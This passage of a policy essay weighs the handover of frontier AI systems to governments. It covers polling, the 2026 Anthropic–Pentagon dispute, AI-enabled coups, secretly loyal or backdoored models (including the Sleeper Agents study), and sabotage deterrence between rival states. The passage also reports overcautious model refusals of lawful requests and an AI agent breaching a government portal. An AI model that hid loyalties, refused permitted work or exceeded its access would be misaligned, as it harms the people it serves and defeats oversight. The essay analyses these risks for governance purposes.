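The measure also leaves out most of what makes a government legitimate. It treats a citizen's stake and a shareholder's stake as amounts of the same thing. But citizens have rights against their government whether or not they own anything, each has one vote, and together they can remove their leaders. Shareholders vote in proportion to their money. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also decide on other people's behalf. The comparison is strained, because investors who dislike how a fund votes can only move their money, and people with no money can't do that. In his illustration, some shares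 carry 1,000 votes each, so control would be more concentrated than ownership.

The coefficient is more useful as a measure of who would profit. But a government that owned the system could share the gains with other countries, just as it could share the taxes it collected from a company.

A developer considering a handover may also face a different comparison from Bostrom's, because many AI companies have had few owners and have not opened their shares to the world. If a million people owned a company in equal parts, the Gini coefficient of its ownership across the world's population would be above 0.999. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would plausibly have even less influence over a privately held American company than under open investment. His calculation supports selling shares widely, but it gives no reason to think a closely held company is more representative than the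 state.

### Choosing the recipient

A company that hands over its system also has to decide who gets it. It might prefer the US government to an international agency, or sign before an election instead of after it. Either choice could shape politics for decades, and nobody authorised the company to make it. On Locke's account, good intentions would not change this. The company owns the weights and can pass on the power that comes with them, but it can't transfer public authority it never had. The recipient must already have that authority from the people it governs.

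The terms of the transfer raise a similar problem. If a company offers its weights in return for a ban on domestic surveillance, it is making policy that voters may or may not want. The company can answer that anyone may refuse to take part in what they consider wrong, and that refusing to sell to the police is not the same as ruling over them. That defence works well for a refusal to supply, but it is harder to apply to a contract that would bind future elected governments.

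Keeping the system is also a political choice, since the directors then go on deciding for everyone. The objection is therefore not a reason for the company to keep control, but it does affect how the company should give it up. If the company made a public offer to its home country's legislature, the legislature could decide whether to accept, on what terms and through which body. That would leave the directors much less to decide than a private deal with a minister would. It would still favour the home country, but export rules and reviews of foreign takeovers already push the company that way.

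### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls can show whether Americans would accept state control, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. The state does best when the question is about settling disputes. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a late June poll of 1,690 adults, in which 49% said the US government should have final authority in a dispute over AI safety and 15% said AI companies should. Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically, and 81% of the whole sample wanted the government to be able to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

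Fewer people trust the government's judgement. Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, and 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and more than half chose neither. Anthropic (2026) asked a similar question in a much larger survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov ran in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic had little reason to invent a result so unflattering to AI companies.

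Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports similar results. The firm asked 2,000 adults who should determine whether and how to develop AI that matches or exceeds human experts. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and the companies came fourth. People who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns against superintelligence, and respondents read a description of the controversy before they answered.

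For many voters, it also matters which part of government would oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% said the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% said state governments, 24% said Congress and 11% said the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In total, 61% chose an elected authority, but an agency in the executive branch would answer to the president, whom the fewest people chose.

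Americans seem least willing to let the state override a company on military use. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults taken on 25 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. In the poll, 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29% said they should have to give the military full access. On using emergency laws to force companies to comply, 45% were opposed and 35% were in favour. ITIF is a think tank that receives money from technology companies, but the poll's wording stated the government's national security case fairly plainly.

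Only one of these polls asked about running the system. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that "none of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business, and fewer chose the US government or private firms alone. People who worried about China leading in AI were more likely to favour the US government or private firms. The paper treats "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the options. A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in September, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that people wanted companies and the government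 to manage AI together.

Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. This does not mean they would support a state project. Some would presumably object just as strongly to a government building it, since 30% of respondents to a Bryson Gillette survey the year before thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

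Trust in the state also changes with the party in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively. In October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling the issue. If public acceptance of state control depended on one president's popularity, it could disappear within a single term.

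### Making a state recipient more legitimate

Legislation would help most. A statute could name the body that receives the system and set its purpose, powers and budget, after a debate in which both parties had to take a position. A vote means little if members do not know what they are voting for, as happened when Congress funded the atomic bomb during the war, so the law would also need to give some legislators full access to the programme. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had such access after 1946, but it grew so close to the industry that Congress abolished it in 1977, which suggests giving the task to more than one committee.

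A promise in a statute means little if nobody can enforce it in court. Congress could let people harmed by the system sue, and let state attorneys general sue for residents who do not know they have been harmed. A secret court would be a poor substitute for an ordinary one. The United States has had a secret court for intelligence surveillance since 1978, and it usually hears only the government's side. For years it approved the collection of records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law did not allow it.

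The recipient could also publish the rules for the model's behavior without publishing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents that describe how their models should behave and what they should refuse to do. A ministry that took over a model and classified the equivalent document would be telling citizens less than a private company had. Published rules would also help foreigners, who could not vote on them but could see what the system was meant to do to them and complain to their own governments.

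The fourth safeguard is a way to reverse the transfer. Locke's requirement of consent applies to how a government behaves as well as to how it began, and people who cannot withdraw a power no longer really consent to it. The simplest method is an expiry date, after which the decision rights lapse unless the legislature votes to renew them. Bostrom suggests a technical method for a related purpose, in which data centres keep running only while enough of a group of countries send them signed messages. A legislature or a court could hold some of the keys in the same way, so that it could shut down the computers of an agency that ignored the law.

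State control is much easier to reverse for some decision rights than for others. A company can release its model the day after a government veto expires. Returning custody of the model is harder, because the ministry may have kept an undetected copy and the company may no longer employ anyone who knows how to use the model.

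## Would state control lead to military use or a seizure of power?

A ministry that holds the weights can use the model in ways the company had forbidden. The American armed forces already use commercial models, but after a handover the state alone would decide the limits on military use. The best evidence of how a government treats a developer's limits is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic was selling the department a model, not handing over control of it, and wanted to keep two usage limits in the contract.

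### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work with looser terms than ordinary customers get. The department could use them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). But Anthropic had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

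Officials did not at first treat these limits as a danger. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept these two.

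Amodei gave Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, where a mistake could be grave. This is a technical judgement that a better model could change. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can already buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine these records for millions of people. The department has a stronger complaint about this second reason, because Congress normally decides whether the law is adequate.

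The department maintained that it obeys the law and that a supplier should not impose further restrictions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It could therefore have accepted the limits without giving up much, unless it expected its needs to change. Its policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the secretary can rewrite it.

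Michael also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a software company during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a say in operations beyond the usage limits.

### Threats, and a ban

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make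 Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

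Officials did other things that make it hard to believe they saw Claude as a threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

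### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. The company accepted "all lawful purposes", much the same wording Anthropic had refused, and published parts of the contract to show that it had limits too. It said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in social credit systems.

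In the first published version, the clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control, so the department could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. After heavy criticism, the parties clarified the limits on surveillance. The department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

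OpenAI relied more on technical control. It would run the model only in the cloud, keep its own safety software around it, and have staff with security clearances stay involved. It argued that cloud-only deployment ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to a drone as long as the connection held.

In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He was an angry competitor and may have been too harsh. Anthropic had written firmer limits but could not see what the department asked Claude to do. If OpenAI's safety software works as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so outsiders cannot tell what it could do about a breach.

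### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each statute. In California, Lin first suspended the measures and then, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the department had it. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

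The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the second case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

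The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to stop it working as the government needs, and Anthropic argued that Congress meant sabotage. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas called manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the statute concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the majority had stretched the word beyond what Congress intended.

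The judges in the majority said their ruling did not conflict with Lin's, because the statute she interpreted concerns an "adversary" and the one before them covers "any person". But the courts do disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the designation followed from the failed negotiations. Lin's account seems to fit the government's conduct better, since a department that only wanted a more willing supplier had no need to stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

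The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics contractor that would not send its staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There was no public sign of a decision by the start of December.

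Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Anthropic's products. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was still a risk because it forbade battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint is broader than the court case supports, since RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. About ten days later Anthropic opened its latest Mythos model to cybersecurity teams in the American public sector that pass its own verification programme, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic was therefore deciding which government teams could use one of its most powerful tools while the Pentagon called it a security risk.

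### What leverage a supplier has

Anthropic kept its two limits, and the government did not force it to drop them. The company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of its refusal. But it listed on the stock market on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, so a leading developer can evidently survive this kind of punishment, though a smaller one might not.

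The limits protected the public much less, because the department could go to a competitor the same day. One company's refusal stops a military use only if the other capable suppliers also refuse or the law forbids that use. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their companies kept selling to the government.

Once Claude was on the department's systems, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits. It could still sue over the contract or decline to renew it, and it had trained Claude to refuse some requests. Its main leverage was control of the next model, because deployed versions of Claude do not change and the department has to wait for Anthropic to train a replacement. Officials who had just banned the company were soon asking about Mythos, which is consistent with jhallard's description of a model as a depreciating asset.

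If Anthropic had transferred the weights, staff and research programme to the department in 2025, and the same disagreement had arisen a year later, Hegseth could have changed the rules with a memorandum. He would not have needed to threaten a company with a deadline. If the department had broken any limits in the transfer agreement, Anthropic could probably have won only damages, as in *Winstar*, and the department could have classified the dispute. Individual researchers could still have resigned.

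The refusals trained into Claude would have lasted only until the department removed them, and they are a clumsy protection anyway. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused requests unrelated to Anthropic's two limits, including ones about threat assessments and intercepted messages that described violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had similar trouble with the commercial version in 2025, and Anthropic fixed it. Military officers have good reason to dislike software that might unexpectedly refuse a lawful order.

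A state could make the limits stronger than any company can. If Congress wrote them into the law authorising a transfer, they would bind every later secretary of war and every supplier, and elected legislators would have set them. But Congress might not pass them. In 2026 it left the matter to the department and the courts.

Giving the system to a civilian agency would not necessarily keep it out of military hands. The Atomic Energy Commission had custody of every American nuclear weapon when it began work in 1947. Truman transferred the first few to the armed forces in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the end of the decade the military held most of the stockpile. Each transfer had a reasonable military justification. A civilian agency with a powerful AI system would get similar requests and would find them hard to refuse in a crisis.

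### Coups without soldiers

A government that overrides usage limits to win a war still answers to courts and voters. The more extreme fear is that someone would use the system to escape that accountability. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a small research organisation, argue that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They consider coups by heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI projects.

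The argument that state control could lead to a seizure of power starts from the fact that a coup has always needed many people. People have to occupy the parliament, arrest the opposition and keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided force, legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. Even a leader who never attempts a coup has to consider that people may refuse to take part in one.

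Soldiers and officials can refuse a leader's orders, and advanced AI could remove this check by replacing them. An army might automate drones first, then logistics, then guards and patrols, and a government might do the same with its analysts and administrators. Each step would save money or lives and would need no sinister motive. If the systems obeyed the head of state personally, instead of the law or the chain of command, he would have a force that could not refuse him. "AI-Enabled Coups" calls this singular loyalty. It argues that automating part of the armed forces could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

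In the dispute over Claude, the D.C. Circuit treated a model that may refuse its users as a supply risk, and for someone planning an operation it is one. According to the coup argument, though, a model that refuses unlawful orders would help prevent a coup, as reluctant soldiers did in Seoul. Both concerns are reasonable, and a state could address much of both by publishing exactly which orders a military AI must refuse and testing that it refuses only those. A supplier's terms of service are a poor place to decide which orders a model should refuse, but under the "all lawful uses" demand, nobody outside the department would have any say in that decision.

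### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

People who build an AI system could train it to be secretly loyal to them. A military robot might pass every test and follow lawful orders for years, then side with its maker in a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* is particularly concerned about AI that helps build its own successors, because a secretly loyal system could pass that loyalty on to the next generation without further human help.

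Some laboratory evidence suggests that a builder could hide a political loyalty in an AI system. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. These experiments were fairly simple, and nobody has shown a model with a political loyalty hidden well enough to survive a serious audit. But they suggest that an inspector who can only question a system may miss what its builder put there.

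The third danger is exclusive access. If one group controls a much better model than anyone else has, it can run many copies as strategists, hackers, propagandists and weapons designers. The group's lead may grow if the model also speeds up AI research. It might use this lead for months to weaken rivals or gain influence over officials before doing anything illegal. A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public to prevent misuse can create the same situation, because its own staff and chosen partners still have access. Mythos, which is available only to vetted users, is a mild example.

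A handover changes who is best placed to use each of these routes.

| Route | If the company keeps control | After a full handover |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people who could refuse | A head of state or general, who must persuade a supplier to provide the systems | A head of state or general, who already has them |
| Hidden loyalties | Executives and senior engineers | Officials who direct the project, and the same engineers |
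| Exclusive access | Executives | Officials who may also control police, intelligence agencies and armed forces |

### The safeguards they propose

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write rules against helping with a coup into their models' instructions and their government contracts. They say models should obey the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to hide loyalties in a new model or get around security. They want several independent groups to test whether models follow these rules, and auditors to check the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. They also want security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from secretly altering a model or using a version without safeguards. Finally, they want developers to share their best capabilities with several independent parties, such as different branches of government and outside researchers,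 so that no small group is far ahead of everyone else.

The paper argues that governments should require all of this through law and purchasing, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Government AI should not serve one party's interests. The armed forces should buy from several suppliers, and no individual should direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. The paper advises against merging AI development into one project unless necessary to reduce other risks, and recommends that any plan for such a project include protections against a coup from the beginning.

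Companies can already take some of these measures, such as hiring auditors and publishing their rules, without anyone's permission. But the remaining measures depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A president has little reason to limit how many autonomous weapons he controls, and a chief executive who wanted an AI system to be secretly loyal to him would try to choose the auditor. Legislators would probably have to act before the systems were in use.

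The 2026 dispute exposed a gap in the rule about several suppliers. The department buys from several AI companies, but it now asks each to accept the same terms and has excluded one that refused. Buying from several companies protects the department against a hidden flaw in a single company's model. It offers much less protection against an unlawful order, because no remaining supplier has kept the right to refuse one, apart from whatever limits OpenAI negotiated.

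### One project or several

If a developer hands its system to a national government, the country's other developers might end up in the same programme. Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) considered how such a single project would affect competition, security and the concentration of power, and found the effect on power the clearest.

When several projects are at a similar level, each has rivals whose models can detect its hacking, counter its propaganda and check its claims. Competition for customers also pushes them to sell their best systems widely, which spreads the benefits and makes a secret advantage harder to keep. A single project would have more computing power than any of its predecessors, no domestic rival and less need for customers. If the state ran it, the state's leaders might control both the most powerful AI and the armed forces.

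The essay is much less certain about racing and security. A single project could spend more on security but would also be a more attractive target. Forethought concluded only tentatively that centralising would be a bad idea, and said much would depend on how a project was governed. It also thought people might achieve more by improving whichever arrangement emerges, one project or several, than by campaigning for either.

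Having several projects also means having more leaders who might attempt a takeover. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of attempting one, and an attempt would succeed half the time if there were only one project. With one project, the risk of a successful takeover is then 1%. Four projects would produce about four times as many attempts, so they would be safer than one only if resistance from rivals cut the success rate below one in eight. That seems plausible while the companies are only months apart, as Amodei says they are. It would be much less plausible if one pulled far ahead, because the others would then add risk without providing much of a check.

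### The case for the state

Armed forces may need these systems for legitimate defence. A missile or a swarm of drones can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each response, and a country that refused to automate at all could lose a war to one that did. Someone has to provide that capability, and a public body with a command structure, military law and a budget set by Congress is a more natural owner than a business. A supporter of state control would see the danger of obedient machines as a reason to write good rules for them. Leaving the weights in private hands would not stop the army from automating.

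States also have protections that companies lack. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues studied regimes from 1950 to 1990 and found that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The United States is many times richer than that. Judges can stop a president, as they did in the steel seizure, and voters can replace him. The 2026 case partly supports this view. Lin ruled against the government within six months, but the D.C. Circuit then let the government's second designation stand.

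*AI-Enabled Coups* would answer that this good record comes from a period when every army consisted of people. Elections and courts also protect a country less well against a leader already in office. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress and suspended the courts, and he succeeded because the army backed him. A handover would give its recipient a system that might make such backing easier to get.

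Company leaders could also try to seize power, and they face weaker formal checks than governments do. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days because most of the staff had threatened to leave, and voters had no say in either event. A chief executive with a secretly loyal model and a long lead over competitors could do enormous damage, and there might be no inspector with the right to check the model for hidden loyalties.

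But a chief executive has no army. To take over a country, he would probably have to get systems secretly loyal to him into the armed forces or win over officials, and the state would have chances to stop him. The department tests each Claude model before approving it for use, though behavioural tests could miss a well-hidden loyalty. As long as the company builds the system and the state buys it, each can catch some of what the other might do. A full handover puts both roles under one authority, so the outside check has to come from Congress, the courts or an auditor with access to the weights and training data. A government that set up such an audit before taking custody would have a much better claim to be trusted than one that promised to do it later.

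## How would rival states react?

An audit backed by Congress or the courts might reassure Americans that their government could not use the system against them. It would be much less reassuring to the Chinese or Russian government, which would want to know what the United States meant to do with the system abroad. A rival that felt threatened could speed up its own programme, steal the system, sabotage it or try to negotiate limits.

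The Soviet Union reacted to the first atomic project by stealing American secrets, starting before the United States had tested a bomb, and by racing to build a bomb of its own. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme.

### Why a government's system looks more threatening

A company trains a powerful model because it expects to sell it. If a government takes the same model out of commercial use, foreign planners will suspect another purpose, probably a military one. The government also controls an army, intelligence agencies and perhaps nuclear weapons, so after a handover it could directly use the most capable system against another country. If the company kept control, it would first have to agree to supply its government, and it might insist on usage limits, as Anthropic did.

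Rivals would also see less of the system. Companies publish test results and sell access to their models, which gives outsiders a rough idea of what the models can do. A classified project would publish nothing, so a cautious rival would assume the worst about what its system could do.

Foreign governments may not see much difference between an American AI company and the American state. Anthropic let US agencies use its models for offensive cyber operations, and the military used Claude in the Iran war. Americans draw similar conclusions about Chinese developers from China's 2017 intelligence law. If Beijing already assumes that Washington can use whatever its companies build, it would learn little from a formal handover. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on how its models are used is some of the best public evidence against that assumption, and after a full handover no company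 could refuse.

A transfer to a civilian agency, under a published law that restricts military use, should alarm rivals less than a transfer to the Department of War. Rivals would still have reason to be sceptical, since the civilian Atomic Energy Commission gradually lost custody of US nuclear weapons to the armed forces.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the best-known account of how rivals would respond. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang was then head of Scale AI, which sold data services to AI companies and the US military.

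Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it might gain a cyberweapon that could wreck China's infrastructure, or a way to find China's hidden nuclear missiles, and China would be unable to defend itself. China's leaders therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. American leaders can reason the same way about a Chinese project. Each side expects the other to disable any project aimed at dominance, so neither starts one.

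Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either side would have brought devastating retaliation. They expect a state to start with the least visible methods and escalate if those fail.

| Step | What the rival does | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
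| Espionage | Reads developers' messages, hacks their phones, watches their sites | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights, corrupts a training run, makes chips fail more often | A disappointing model or unreliable equipment |
| Overt cyberattack | Deletes code, or disables data centres and the power plants that supply them | An obvious attack, perhaps without a clear culprit |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or power plants | An act of war |
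| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | A general crisis |

They think a state could not protect its project well enough to escape the threat. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

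*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes the kind of government AI project that an advisory commission recommended to Congress in 2024. It argues that a compound in the American desert would be easy to watch by satellite, and that many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because so many of the best are. China would see the project as a bid for dominance and would not wait for it to succeed. The objection applies to a handover that feeds such a project, and much less to one that gives a civilian agency a copy of the weights for testing. Private projects could also be targets. The paper describes several companies as already running their own "AI Manhattan Projects", and a rival that feared one of those would have the same reasons to disable it.

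*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and argues that keeping it stable would take deliberate work. The paper recommends that each side make clear in advance what would provoke each step of escalation, build its largest data centres far from cities, and improve its cyberattacks so that it need not resort to missiles. It also recommends that both sides refrain from fortifying their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections could show which data centres only serve ordinary customers, so that a nervous rival would leave those alone. In the paper's view, the standoff would probably not last for decades, but it would give both sides good reason to accept inspections.

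### A simple model of the rival's choice

A handover could change a rival's decision about whether to sabotage the system. In a simple model, let p be the chance, as the rival sees it, that the other state will use the system to dominate it. Let L be the loss the rival would then suffer, and C what the rival would lose by sabotaging the system, including through any retaliation. The rival sabotages the system if p × L is greater than C.

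These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the quantities. Suppose L is 100 and C is 20, so that sabotage is worthwhile for the rival once p exceeds 0.2. While a company holds the system, the rival puts p at 0.1, so its expected loss is 10 and it holds back. A handover raises p to 0.3 and the expected loss to 30, so the rival attacks. If the state also protects the system better than the company did, raising C to 40, the rival holds back again.

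So the state's protection could make up for the alarm its ownership causes, but the alarm might come first. A rival could change its mind on the day of the announcement, while Thiergart and colleagues expect a company to need up to six months to switch on the strongest security. During those months p would be 0.3 and C still 20, and the rival would know that its chance to act was running out. A government that wanted to avoid this would finish the secure site before taking custody of the weights.

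The rival could also see strong defences as preparation for a bid for dominance. If it therefore raised p from 0.3 to 0.45, its expected loss from not attacking would be 45, and it would attack even though the defences would increase its losses from attacking. This is the reasoning behind the advice not to fortify.

C also depends on the rival's method. For a missile strike on American soil, C might be far above 40. For quietly corrupting a training run, it might be only 5, low enough for the rival to act even when p is 0.1 and a company holds the system. The model therefore predicts some spying and interference under either owner. A handover matters if it pushes the rival towards methods that could start a war.

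The rule also assumes that sabotage works. If an attack would only halve the danger, then at p = 0.3 it would reduce the rival's expected loss by 15. The rival would hold back if it stood to lose 20 by attacking. A rival that doubts its hackers would succeed is therefore less of a threat, at least until it considers using missiles instead.

### Is the threat stable?

Barnett and Scher doubt that mutual threats of sabotage would stay stable, because each state would have to be able to see the other's project and interfere with it. States could plausibly do both while training takes many thousands of chips in large buildings. This would become less plausible if researchers learned to train equally dangerous systems with far fewer chips.

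Deterrence by sabotage also limits how secure a project can be. Barnett and Scher point out that protection would have to be strong enough to keep the weights from terrorists but weak enough to let a rival state spy on the project and sabotage it. On RAND's scale, that probably means stopping at SL3 or SL4. But the main security argument for state control is that it would help developers reach SL5, which is meant to resist the most capable states. A government that reached SL5 would weaken the deterrent, and a rival that expected this might act before the work was finished.

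It would also be hard to tell when a state had crossed the line. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI systems improve in many small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. Companies are approaching that point gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when one had reached it, so a rival could strike too early or wait too long.

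States have tried this kind of prevention against nuclear programmes, with mixed results. The malware at Natanz destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The episode shows that fear can lead a government to consider attacking a rival's programme, but also that a superpower may let a rival's breakthrough happen even when it has the means to interfere.

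A defender of MAIM could reply that timing matters more with AI, since a delay of a few months would remove the lead of a project that is only months ahead. This seems right, and it is the best reason to think states would be tempted by covert sabotage, but it does not make open attacks on a nuclear-armed country much more credible. The claim that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers is hard to test, because no state has acknowledged sabotaging a rival's training run and a successful covert attack might never come to light.

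A handover would make rival states more likely to mistake accidents for attacks. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover but can make an honest failure look like sabotage. AI agents can also cause trouble that resembles an attack. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia is a US ally and OpenAI is a company, so it was easy to believe the breach was unintentional. If an agent from a secret American government project had got into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had much more reason to treat it as deliberate.

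### The US National Project

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their 2025 research agenda describes four possible futures. In one, a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. They based this scenario on earlier writing by Aschenbrenner and Amodei.

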